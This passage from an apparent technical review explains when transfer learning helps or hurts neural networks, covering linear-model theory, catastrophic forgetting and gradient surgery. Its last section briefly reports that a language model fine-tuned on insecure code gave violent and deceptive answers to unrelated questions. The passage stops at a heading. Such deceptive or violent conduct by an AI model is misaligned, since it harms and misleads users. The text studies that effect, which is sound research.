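Training on a related source task helps because it builds features that the target task can reuse. If the network already has the features the target needs, fine-tuning only has to learn a readout, which takes far fewer examples than learning the features too. Features that cover only part of what the target needs help when target examples are scarce, but they can hurt performance once there are enough examples to train a network from scratch.

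Much of the support for this explanation comes from mathematical analysis of very small networks, whose expected error researchers can calculate exactly. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) gives the clearest analysis. It shows how similarity, the amount of data and the training method interact, though its model is far too simple to predict what a language model will do.

### A source that leaves one feature

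In this model, each input is a list of d random numbers, and each task is to predict a weighted sum of them. The source task has weights β(s) and the target task has weights β(t), both of length 1. The angle θ between β(s) and β(t) measures how similar the tasks are. At 0° the tasks are identical, and at 90° knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to the other. The labels contain random noise with variance σ².

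Tahir and colleagues study a deep linear network, which multiplies the input by several matrices in turn. It can only compute weighted sums of the input, however many layers it has, but its features still change during training. They prove that if the network starts with very small weights and trains on unlimited source data, all its features end up as multiples of one number, the answer to the source task, and keep no other information about the input.

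If only the last layer then trains on the target, it can do no more than rescale that number. The target's weights split into two parts,

β(t) = cos θ × β(s) + sin θ × ν,

where ν has length 1 and is perpendicular to β(s). The last layer can learn the first part by multiplying the source answer by cos θ. It can't express the second part at all, so an error of sin²θ remains however many examples there are. The expected squared error after training on n examples is

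sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The second term is the error from estimating one number from noisy examples. It contains sin²θ as well as σ² because the part of the target that the features can't represent acts as extra noise.

A network trained from scratch can express any target in this model, but it has to estimate d weights instead of one. With fewer examples than weights, many solutions fit the examples, and training from very small weights finds the shortest. If n = γd, with γ below 1, that solution recovers on average a fraction γ of the target. The expected error is

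((1 − γ)² + γσ²)/(1 − γ) = (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ).

Here 1 − γ is the part of the target that training has missed, and the other term comes from noise. With more examples than weights, the error comes only from noise and equals σ²/(γ − 1).

### More target data requires a closer source

The next table applies these formulas with d = 500 and σ² = 0.04, the values in Tahir and colleagues' simulations. A network that always output zero would have an error of 1. At the break-even angle, transfer and training from scratch do equally well.

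| Target examples | From scratch | Source at 30° | Source at 60° | Source at 90° | Break-even angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 64° |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 47° |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 37° |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 12° |

The more target data there is, the more similar a source has to be to help. A source at 60° helps a little with 100 target examples but hurts with 250, because the extra examples greatly improve the network trained from scratch but barely improve the transferred network, which has only one number to learn.

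Without label noise, transfer hurts when γ is greater than cos²θ, meaning that training from scratch would recover a larger share of the target than the source feature captures. For a source at 60°, cos²θ is 0.25, so transfer hurts beyond 125 examples. The noise in the table raises this limit to about 130. Noise generally favours transfer in this model because it adds more error when the network has to estimate 500 weights than when it has to estimate one.

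The rule fails when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. At n = d, the network trained from scratch has just enough weights to fit all the noise, and its error becomes infinite. Between about 480 and 520 examples, even a source at 90° does better than training from scratch. Tahir and colleagues call this anomalous positive transfer. The network has learned nothing from the source that is useful for the target, and it still does no better than one that always answers zero.

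This anomaly comes from a weak baseline. It disappeared in simulations when Tahir and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to training from scratch. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) therefore defines negative transfer as doing worse than ridge regression, which applies such a penalty to a linear model. With the best penalty, the standard formula for ridge regression gives an error for training from scratch of 0.53 at 250 examples, 0.30 at 400 and 0.18 at 500. With this baseline, the error falls steadily as examples are added, and the required similarity rises steadily.

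Tahir and colleagues prove that, with plenty of target data, penalising the last layer of the transferred network increases its error for any source less than 90° from the target. The network's features already capture too little of the target, and the penalty weakens what they do capture.

### When all the weights can change

Most of the language-model experiments in earlier sections trained more than the last layer. For full fine-tuning, Tahir and colleagues find that the error with n below d is

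scratch error + (1 − γ)(1 − 2 cos θ).

The break-even angle is now 60° for any number of examples below d, because 1 − 2 cos θ is zero at that angle. The table uses the same values as before.

| Target examples | From scratch | Source at 30° | Source at 60° | Source at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 1.61 |
| 250 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
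| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With n examples, fine-tuning changes the network's weights in only n of the d possible directions. In those directions, it replaces the source solution with whatever fits the target. In the others, the network keeps the source solution, while a network trained from scratch stays near zero. Fine-tuning therefore helps if the source's weights are closer to the target's than zero is. Since both sets of weights have length 1, this is true when the angle between them is less than 60°. At 60°, zero, the source and the target form an equilateral triangle, so the two distances are equal.

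Training all the weights isn't always better than training only the last layer. With a source at 90° and 100 examples, training all the weights gives an error of 1.61. Training only the last layer, which can learn to ignore a useless feature, gives 1.01. With 400 examples, training all the weights gives 0.56, while training only the last layer still gives 1.00.

When the linear model has more training examples than weights, only one solution fits best, and full fine-tuning reaches it from any starting point, so the source task makes no difference. This resembles the results for BERT, where the large effects of a source task almost disappeared with full training sets. But BERT had far more weights than training examples, so the linear model can't fully explain those results.

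These results assume unlimited source data. Tahir and colleagues also analyze limited, noisy source data. With 600 source examples and the same noise as before, the break-even angle for full fine-tuning falls from 60° to 53°. The source has to be more similar to the target to make up for the errors the network learned from the source data.

### Learning only what is missing

Real networks are nonlinear, and a target task often needs several features, some of which the network has already learned from the source task. Tahir and colleagues tested this case with small ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. They used a fixed network with 100 hidden units to generate the target answers, then removed some of those units to create a source task that lacked a known fraction of the target's features.

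After training on the source, the network's features closely matched those of the source function. Retraining only the last layer left an error floor that grew with the number of missing units. Training from scratch had no such floor, and doubling the data cut its error by more than half. Comparing the floor with the error from scratch training predicted roughly where transfer would start to hurt, and the prediction improved as the target dataset grew. The linear model's main conclusion therefore also held for these networks, though they were small and the data was artificial.

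Fine-tuning can also add features that pretraining missed. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a target with m + 1 features, of which pretraining has already found m. They prove that if d, the size of the input, is large compared with m², fine-tuning can find the last feature with a number of examples that is proportional to d and does not grow with m. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples.

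In their experiment, m was 20 and d was 500. A network starting from scratch would have to find 21 features of 500 numbers each, or 10,500 numbers, from 4,000 examples. The pretrained network had to find only 500 new numbers.

The training method made a large difference. Training only the last layer couldn't add the missing feature. Ordinary full fine-tuning fitted the training examples almost perfectly but distorted the old features. The network had much lower error on new examples when the last layer learned much faster than the hidden layer, or when a penalty kept the hidden weights close to their starting values. So a source task can teach a network most of the features it needs and still help little if fine-tuning damages them.

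### Very different datasets can share features

If shared features explain transfer, comparing two datasets directly can be misleading. Tahir and colleagues prove this for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their setting, both tasks have the same inputs and the same noise, so the divergence equals the average squared difference between the two tasks' answers, divided by twice the noise variance.

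Suppose the target's answers are the source's answers with the sign reversed. With σ² = 0.04, the divergence is 50, the largest possible for weights of length 1. Yet both tasks use the same feature, so the last layer only has to learn to multiply it by −1. A source at 60° to the target has a divergence of only 12.5 but leaves an error of 0.75. If the target instead multiplies the source's answers by −10, −100 or larger factors, the divergence grows without limit, but the feature stays the same.

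This argument assumes that only the last layer trains, or at least that the readout can adapt without keeping parts of the old solution. With full fine-tuning on fewer than d examples, the network keeps the source solution in some directions, and the error rises with the squared difference between the tasks' answers. The formula for full fine-tuning gives an error of 3.21 with 100 examples when the source's answers are reversed, compared with 0.81 from scratch. In this linear model, the divergence is therefore a good guide to transfer under full fine-tuning but a poor one when only the last layer trains.

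The proof also shows only that distance can fail to predict transfer, not that it usually does. Simple embeddings of the data could still be used to find good source tasks in the varied collections described earlier.

### Where transfer stops helping

Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, looked for the limits of transfer in classification. They trained two-layer networks on a source task, froze the features, and trained a new last layer on the target task. They compared these networks with one trained from scratch and one with fixed random features.

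In one experiment, the source task was to tell handwritten A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S. The target task replaced E with F and J with I. With few target examples, transferred features outperformed training from scratch by up to 15%. The gap closed as the number of examples grew, and training from scratch eventually did better. Transferred features outperformed random ones throughout.

Gerace and colleagues generated artificial inputs from hidden features and labelled them with a known rule, so that they could vary task similarity more precisely. Changing some of the features had much the same effect as keeping the features and changing the rule. Transfer beat training from scratch when target data were scarce or the tasks were closely related, as in Tahir and colleagues' model. For some unrelated tasks, the transferred features did even worse than random ones because they had become too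 specialised to the source task.

Fine-tuning all the weights afterwards helped when the tasks were less related and there were plenty of target examples. With few examples, fine-tuning made the network overfit, meaning it fitted chance details of the training examples and did worse on new ones.

Feature reuse can also explain why transfer is stronger in one direction than the other. Gerace and colleagues transferred features between a task with all the letters and an easier one with only some of them. With few target examples, the gain was about 10% from the harder task to the easier one and about 5% in the other direction. They found a similar difference between artificial tasks with 400 and 100 hidden features. The 100 features were all among the 400, so transfer from the easier task left out 300 features that the harder task needed.

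Which direction works better depends on more than difficulty. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, found that first learning a weighted sum helped a network learn the square of that sum, but first learning a complicated fifth-degree function did not help with a simpler second-degree function of a similar sum. They suggest that the harder source had taught the network rapidly varying features that the target didn't need. A hard source is useful if its features include those of the target, as they did with the letters.

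### Features that fit the source too closely

In Tahir and colleagues' model, pretraining removes everything from the features except the source answer, which is an extreme case. Lauditi and colleagues studied networks with infinitely many hidden units, in which they could vary how strongly training changes the features. In their simplest case, pretraining gives extra weight to the source direction but keeps the others. With unlimited source data, no label noise and only the readout trained on the target, their formula for the error can take the form

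(1 − γ) × [sin²θ + cos²θ/(1 + χγ)²].

γ is again the number of target examples divided by d, and χ is the extra weight on the source direction. If χ is zero, the error is 1 − γ, the same as when training from scratch. Any positive χ lowers the error unless the source is at 90° to the target, in which case χ has no effect.

For example, suppose the source direction has five times the weight of the others (χ = 4) and there are 250 target examples for 500 inputs. The error is 0.17 for a source at 30°, 0.39 at 60° and 0.50 at 90°, compared with 0.50 from scratch. If pretraining is so strong that only the source direction remains, the error becomes sin²θ, as in Tahir and colleagues' model. A source at 60° then gives an error of 0.75, which is worse than training from scratch. Much of the harm in that model therefore comes from removing the other directions from the features rather than from adding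 the source direction.

Limited source data can also cause problems, because a network that learns strong features from too few examples gives extra weight to chance patterns in them. In the extreme case where only one direction survives, even a source identical to the target can hurt. With 250 source examples for 500 inputs, the surviving feature typically leaves an error of 0.5, however much target data there is. A network trained from scratch on more than 250 target examples would do better.

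Lauditi and colleagues found similar patterns with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they froze the features and trained only the readout, stronger feature learning on the source lowered the error when there were few target images, but the advantage shrank as they added more. In another test, they trained a network on 10,000 images from two classes, then trained all its weights on 200 images from two others. Transfer lowered the error at every strength of feature learning they tried on the target.

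How much a network reuses its features also depends on the size of its weights before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear networks in which each input feature has its own path to the output. Fine-tuning these networks can be biased towards features that were useful for the source task, and towards solutions that use only a few features. Anguita and colleagues prove that both biases can't be at their strongest at once.

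A strong preference for features learned on the source task works best when the target task needs all of them. If the target needs only a tenth of them, a weaker preference can work better, because the network also has to learn which features to ignore. When the initial weights are badly chosen, training on the source task first makes no difference, even if the two tasks share all their features.

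Anguita and colleagues tested the theory on an image network pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two more. As the theory predicted, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved the results after fine-tuning. Some differences between settings were not statistically significant, and the researchers could not control how many features the photographs shared.

### Why distance matters less for a pretrained language model

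All these models of transfer use a single source task, or a few closely related ones, but a pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with features for many tasks. A target task can differ greatly from each of those tasks and still need only features the model already has.

A small extension of Tahir and colleagues' example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the target equally combines 20 source tasks that are at right angles to one another. The target is then about 77° from each source. With 100 target examples, a network pretrained on only one source task has an error of 0.96 after retraining its last layer, worse than the 0.81 of a network trained from scratch. A network with features for all 20 tasks can express the target completely and has to estimate only 20 numbers. The standard formula for linear regression gives it an expected error of about 0.01.

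Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove a more general result for tasks that share a set of features and differ only in their readouts. Once a network has learned the features accurately from earlier tasks, the number of examples it needs for a new task depends only on how complex the readout is. The earlier tasks have to be diverse enough that together they require all the shared features, because a network trained on many variations of one task might never learn a feature that the next task requires.

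Extra features can also increase error. If the network in the example had 60 features beyond the 20 it needed, its expected error with 100 examples would rise from 0.01 to about 0.17, because it would have to learn to ignore them. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses when a smaller set of features is better and reports that its conclusions also hold for readouts trained on pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

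This account fits the common view that supervised fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities from pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that many researchers hold this view, partly because about 1,000 examples can be enough to make a model follow instructions reliably. Learning a readout for existing features would need few examples. But the small number of examples doesn't prove that the model is doing this, since Boursier and Flammarion's network learned a new feature from relatively little data.

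Related tasks and rich features do not guarantee a benefit either. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) studies networks that learn to simulate physical systems. With 16 simulations of the target system, a network pretrained on related physics had an error of 0.186, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. The richness of the features did not explain the result. The researchers suggest that pretraining had left the weights in a region from which fine-tuning could not easily reach a good solution. The theories above mostly leave out this possibility because they assume that training always finds the best fit to its examples.

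Fine-tuning may also fail to use existing shared features. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on several tasks about cities developed a shared representation of the cities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on one task with new cities and tested whether the models could use those cities in the other tasks. Fine-tuning on some tasks made this possible. But fine-tuning on tasks that had relied on different internal features when trained alone harmed generalisation, apparently because it stored the new cities outside the shared representation.

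## Why does a mismatched source task sometimes do harm?

A mismatched source task does harm when it uses the same parts of the network as the target task but pushes them towards different answers. Tasks that share nothing can't interfere with each other, so a completely unrelated source is less likely to do harm than one that pairs similar inputs with different answers. This harm is separate from the error that remains when frozen features lack something the target task needs. Theory and experiments on small networks support this explanation fairly well. In tests on language models, freezing shared components and editing conflicting gradients both usually reduced the harm, but neither result rules out other explanations.

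### The effect of one training step

The gradient product that Xia and colleagues used to select training examples follows from the definition of a gradient. A small change δ in the weights changes the loss on task B by about g(B) · δ, where g(B) is the gradient on B and the dot stands for the same weight-by-weight product. One training step on task A changes the weights by δ = −η g(A), where η is the step size. Therefore

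change in loss on B ≈ −η × (g(A) · g(B)).

Take a network with two weights, a gradient of (2, 0) on task A and a step size of 0.01. A step on A lowers the first weight and leaves the second alone. The effect on B depends on B's gradient:

| Gradient on B | g(A) · g(B) | Change in loss on B | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 | −0.06 | Agreement |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | No overlap |
| (−3, 1) | −6 | +0.06 | Conflict |

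If B's loss never depends on the first weight, training on A can't affect B, however long it lasts. Harm therefore requires overlap.

Two tasks can overlap even when the dot product of their gradients is zero. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero because agreement on the first weight cancels conflict on the second. These tasks share both weights, so later steps could still do harm.

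The rule is also accurate only for small steps. If the network has already learned B as well as it can, B's gradient is zero and the rule predicts that training on A will have no effect on B. But B's loss is then at a minimum, so changing any weight B depends on will raise that loss. For example, if the loss on B is (w − 1)² and w starts at 1, moving w by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01, while moving it by 1 raises the loss by 1. The network can therefore forget a well-learned task slowly at first and then faster.

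In a real network, almost every input passes through most of the weights, so it is less obvious what "no overlap" means. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed a network with fixed features in which only the readout learns. Write f(k, x) for the value of feature k on input x, and e(x) for how fast the loss rises as the output for x increases. The gradient product for an input x from one task and an input x′ from the other is then

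[sum over k of f(k, x) × f(k, x′)] × [e(x) × e(x′)].

The first bracket measures how much the two inputs use the same features. If it is zero, training on one input leaves the output for the other unchanged. The second bracket is positive if both outputs need to move in the same direction and negative if they need to move in opposite directions. Overlap is necessary for harm but not sufficient. If the second task is identical to the first, for example, the overlap is complete, but training on it continues the earlier training.

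Ramasesh and colleagues treated features as fixed, a simplification they based on experiments with three kinds of image network. Training on a second task changed the layers near the output much more than the early ones. Resetting those late layers to their values from before that training raised accuracy on the first task more than resetting the early layers did. The conference version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* adds that some methods for preventing forgetting store the two tasks' features in perpendicular directions, which removes the overlap. In ordinary training the overlap is rarely exactly zero, which may be one reason narrow fine-tuning can affect inputs far from the training data.

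### Familiar inputs with new answers

Two tasks can be similar in the features they need or in the readout from features to answers. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) gives an example of each. A network that learns to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and then into low and high, could use the same features with a different readout. A network that learns to count blue squares, and then red circles, needs different features for the second task but could use the same readout.

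In *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, Hiratani (2024) derived the effect of each kind of similarity in a linear network. In this model, one matrix turns a short list of hidden random numbers into a much longer input, and another turns the same numbers into the right answer. Each of the two tasks has its own pair of matrices. The correlation between their input matrices, ρa, measures feature similarity, and the correlation between their answer matrices, ρb, measures readout similarity.

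Suppose the network has fully learned the first task. When it receives an input from the second task, its output is the first task's answer multiplied by ρa, because ρa determines how strongly the new input resembles a familiar one. With answers scaled to an average squared size of 1, the squared error is

1 − 2ρaρb + ρa².

An untrained network that outputs zero has an error of 1. Transfer is the reduction in error from learning the first task:

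transfer = ρa(2ρb − ρa).

Next, the network learns the second task. Its output for an input from the first task is now a mixture of 1 − ρa² times the old answer and ρa times the second task's answer. The error on the first task has risen from zero to ρa²(ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1), so

retention = 1 − ρa²(ρa² − 2ρaρb + 1).

A retention of 1 means no forgetting, and a negative value means the network does worse on the first task than an untrained network would. The table applies both formulas.

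| Similarity of features (ρa) | Similarity of readouts (ρb) | Transfer to the second task | Retention of the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Familiar inputs with unrelated answers are the worst case because the network responds with the old answers at full strength. This doubles the error from 1 to 2, since the network produces a wrong answer as well as missing the right one. On completely unfamiliar inputs, it outputs zero and does no worse than an untrained network. Learning new answers to familiar inputs then erases the old ones, because a network with a single readout can't give two answers to the same input.

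Transfer can do harm even when the answers are positively correlated, because it is negative whenever ρa is more than twice ρb. If ρb is 0.4, making the inputs more familiar helps at first, and transfer rises to 0.16 as ρa goes from 0 to 0.4. Increasing ρa further reduces transfer, which falls to zero at 0.8 and −0.2 at 1.

Deliberately reducing the overlap also reduces the harm in this model. Hiratani analysed networks that switch off a different random set of inputs for each task. Switching off 60% of the inputs has the same effect as multiplying ρa by 0.4. Starting from ρa = 1 and ρb = 0.4, this raises transfer from −0.2 to 0.16 and retention from −0.2 to 0.87. But it also lowers transfer between two identical tasks from 1 to 0.64.

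The predictions also held in simulations with handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks, which makes the inputs unfamiliar, left retention high. Changing which answers went with the inputs made both transfer and retention negative.

The formula for transfer gives the error before any training on the second task. With unlimited data, this linear network learns the second task perfectly regardless of the first, so negative transfer disappears, though forgetting remains. Unlike this network, a language model usually receives an instruction along with the text, so a film review with a new question attached is a slightly different input. How much this reduces the overlap depends on how strongly the model's features reflect the instruction.

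### When is forgetting worst?

In Hiratani's model, learning a second task causes no forgetting of the first when their inputs have nothing in common, because the second task doesn't disturb what the network has learned. There is also no forgetting when the tasks are identical, because nothing needs to change. So in this model, forgetting doesn't always increase as tasks become less alike. The table shows the increase in error on the first task for three ways of varying similarity.

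| Similarity of features (ρa) | Same readout (ρb = 1) | Equally similar readout (ρb = ρa) | Unrelated readout (ρb = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting for some pairs of tasks but not for all. When the readout is the same, forgetting peaks at ρa = 0.5. When both similarities rise together, it peaks at about 0.71. With unrelated readouts, it keeps growing as ρa rises. For a fixed ρb, the formula gives a peak at intermediate ρa only if ρb is above about 0.94.

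Ramasesh and colleagues found such a peak in image networks while trying to explain two results that seemed to conflict. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two animals or two man-made objects, then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were of the same kind. In the other experiment, the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, then trained on a new pair of either two animals or two objects. This time it forgot more about the classes that resembled the new pair.

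Their explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent objects differently, so its features for the two overlap heavily. Objects then fall in the harmful middle range of similarity, where the two tasks share features but need different answers. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so further training on objects barely affects its features for animals.

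Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by adding a third class, "other", to the first task and filling it with varied, unrelated images. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it could reduce forgetting. They then varied similarity gradually by blending the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar second task. Forgetting was greatest for intermediate blends. Blending changes the inputs and the answers together, so this result is closest to the middle column of the table. Blended photographs are artificial, but a more natural test gave a similar result. The researchers trained a network on six groups of images, then replaced the species in the two groups of smaller mammals. Among the four unchanged groups, accuracy fell most for large carnivores, the only group of animals.

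Lee and colleagues reproduced the peak in 2021 with exact equations for small two-layer networks. They trained a student network to imitate two fixed networks, called teachers, one after the other. Each teacher defined one task and had one hidden unit. The student had two hidden units and a separate readout for each task, so it could have learned both tasks perfectly. It still forgot the most when the teachers' features were moderately similar, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting.

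They also simulated wider networks, varying feature similarity and readout similarity separately. When they held one fixed, forgetting peaked at an intermediate level of the other in most cases. This peak occurs more generally than Hiratani's formula predicts, perhaps because a student with separate readouts can learn new answers without overwriting its old ones.

The small student sometimes had lasting trouble with the second task too. Its error on that task fell faster at first when the two tasks were more similar, but only students whose tasks were almost unrelated eventually learned the second one fully. The others got stuck, although the same network could easily learn that task from random starting weights. So further training on the target does not always repair the harm, even with unlimited data.

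*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) offers a possible mechanism. After the first task, the student network relies almost entirely on one of its two hidden units, and the other is almost idle. Training only the idle unit on the second task would avoid forgetting altogether, and gradient descent does roughly this when the tasks are unrelated. When the tasks are identical, it reuses the active unit, which needs no lasting change. When the tasks are partly similar, the active unit is already somewhat useful for the second task, so training adjusts it and uses the idle unit to make up the difference. That adjustment worsens performance on the first task. In the simulations, when the tasks were more similar, the active unit changed faster after the switch and the idle unit grew more slowly. The explanation assumes that the first task leaves some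 units nearly unused, which may not be true of every network.

Graham's 2023 master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared online in 2026, found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on forgetting. A program learned to cross a map in as few steps as possible, trained on an altered version of the map, and then tried the original again. Over 100 trials at each of three map sizes, forgetting varied enormously. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar maps and for very different ones, and it dipped at intermediate similarity instead of peaking there.

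This is weak evidence about neural networks, because the program stored its knowledge in a table with a separate entry for each place and move, so it had no learned features that two maps could share. Graham also measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, which means a shorter route after the second round of training counted as forgetting. Few pairs of maps were very similar or very different, so the averages at the extremes are unreliable.

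### Shared components in language models

Researchers can't derive exact formulas for language models, but they can estimate which components each task depends on. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* did this for sentiment analysis, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets for each. It covered four models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights.

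The researchers ran each model on normal inputs and on damaged ones, such as reviews with the opinion words masked. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in output, and kept the 400 that contributed most for each task. To check the estimates, they replaced the signals in those connections with those from the damaged inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% when they did the same to 400 random connections.

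The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. SQuAD and CoQA are both sets of questions about passages. The last column shows the change in score relative to the score before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Important components in common (%) | Change in score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 33.5 | +23.5 |
| CoQA | SQuAD | 40.0 | +57.0 |
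| Translating software text | Translating everyday sentences | 37.5 | +4.1 |
| Translating everyday sentences | Translating software text | 40.0 | −9.9 |
| Film reviews | SQuAD | 36.3 | −72.3 |
| Film reviews | Translating everyday sentences | 39.8 | −99.3 |
| Translating software text | CoQA | 34.0 | −4.4 |

Tasks of the same type overlapped about as much as tasks of different types, but transfer mostly helped within a type and hurt across types. Whether transfer helps or hurts therefore depends on more than overlap, as we would expect from the product of the two brackets.

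The paper reports that greater overlap went with larger losses, but its detailed results are less consistent. If all the changes it lists for the 24 pairs of different types are losses, the correlation between overlap and loss is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 Small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. This makes the correlation weaker evidence for the explanation than the summary suggests.

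An intervention gives more direct evidence. The researchers froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task and tested it on the second. They ran this experiment on nine combinations of model and tasks, using Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In all nine, the score on the second task was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. The gains ranged from 2% for Qwen2's sentiment score after translation training to 84% for its question-answering score after sentiment training.

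This shows that preventing changes to those components can reduce the harm, which a correlation could not show. It does not prove that the shared components are special. Freezing any large part of a model limits how much fine-tuning can change it, and the researchers did not try freezing an equal number of random components. They also don't report how well the partly frozen models learned the first task. If these models learned less, they would also forget less. A convincing test would compare freezing the shared components with freezing an equal number of random ones, in models that had reached the same score on the first task.

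The gains are also measured against scores that fine-tuning had already lowered, sometimes severely. Training on film reviews cut Qwen2's score for translating software text by 88%. The paper reports a 78% gain for translation after sentiment training, which would bring such a score back to only about a fifth of its original value. Some of the damage may have come from the answer format, if the model had learned to reply to everything with a one-word label.

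### Removing the conflict from the gradients

If conflicting gradients cause harm, removing the conflict during training should reduce it. Gradient surgery does this when a model trains on several tasks at once. It computes each task's gradient separately and checks their product. If the product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of each gradient:

new g(A) = g(A) − [g(A) · g(B) / g(B) · g(B)] × g(B),

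and the same with A and B exchanged. The edited gradient for A is then perpendicular to the original gradient for B, so by the one-step rule it should leave B's loss unchanged.

In the earlier example of conflict, the gradients were (2, 0) for A and (−3, 1) for B. Their sum is (−1, 1), and a step of size 0.01 against it lowers the loss on B by 0.04 but raises the loss on A by 0.02. Surgery changes the gradients to (0.2, 0.6) and (0, 1), which add up to (0.2, 1.6). A step of the same size against this sum lowers the loss on both tasks, by 0.004 on A and 0.01 on B, though B improves more slowly than before.

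Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, applied this to reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics and general chat. They found that the two gradients often conflicted, and that some parts of the model had more conflict than others. If they treated the gradient as a whole, a conflict in one part could therefore lead to edits everywhere. Their modular version checks and edits the gradient separately in each module, such as the attention part of one layer. The next table compares three ways of training on the same mixture. The overall averages also include tests of instruction following, knowledge and logic.

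| Model and training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain mixture | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surgery on the whole gradient | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surgery by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, surgery on the whole gradient | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, surgery by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

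Modular surgery raised the overall average by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen. Surgery on the whole gradient did nearly as well, so most of the benefit came from removing conflicts and little from doing it module by module. The gains were mainly in chat, and Qwen's came largely from one of the three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3.

The results were less consistent when Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third training domain. For Llama, surgery on the whole gradient raised the average from 27.3 with a plain mixture to 30.3, and modular surgery raised it to 32.6. For Qwen, modular surgery raised the plain mixture's average only from 44.6 to 45.0, and surgery on the whole gradient lowered it to 43.0.

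These experiments support the explanation because they change the conflict while keeping the tasks and data the same. But surgery also changes the size of the training steps and the balance between the tasks, and either change could affect the scores. Cai and colleagues also tried a method that puts the tasks' learning signals on a common scale without editing the gradients. On the mixture of mathematics and chat, it gave Qwen an average of 41.9, compared with 40.4 for the plain mixture and 44.9 for modular surgery, so better balance may account for part of the gain. A stricter control would remove random parts of the gradients, of the same size as the conflicting parts.

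Gradient surgery needs gradients from both tasks at every step, so it can't directly explain harm from training on one task after another. Qwen scored 38.3 in chat after training on mathematics and then chat, compared with 47.9 after the same amount of chat training alone. Cai and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Mathematics training made its outputs more predictable, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. A source task can therefore slow later learning by narrowing the range of answers the model tries, whether or not the two tasks' gradients conflict.

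## Why does narrow fine-tuning sometimes change unrelated behaviour?

Narrow fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour when the easiest way for a network to fit the training examples is to change something it uses for many tasks. The best-known cases seem to be exceptions to the rule that distant tasks have little effect on each other. After training on insecure computer code, a language model gave violent and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. After training on outdated names for birds, a model answered as if it were the nineteenth century. The main explanation is that the training strengthened a trait or persona that affects many kinds of answers, and experiments on models' internal features support it fairly well. A theorem about gradients offers a more general explanation, but the experiments published with it used only very simple models.

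### Insecure code and old bird names

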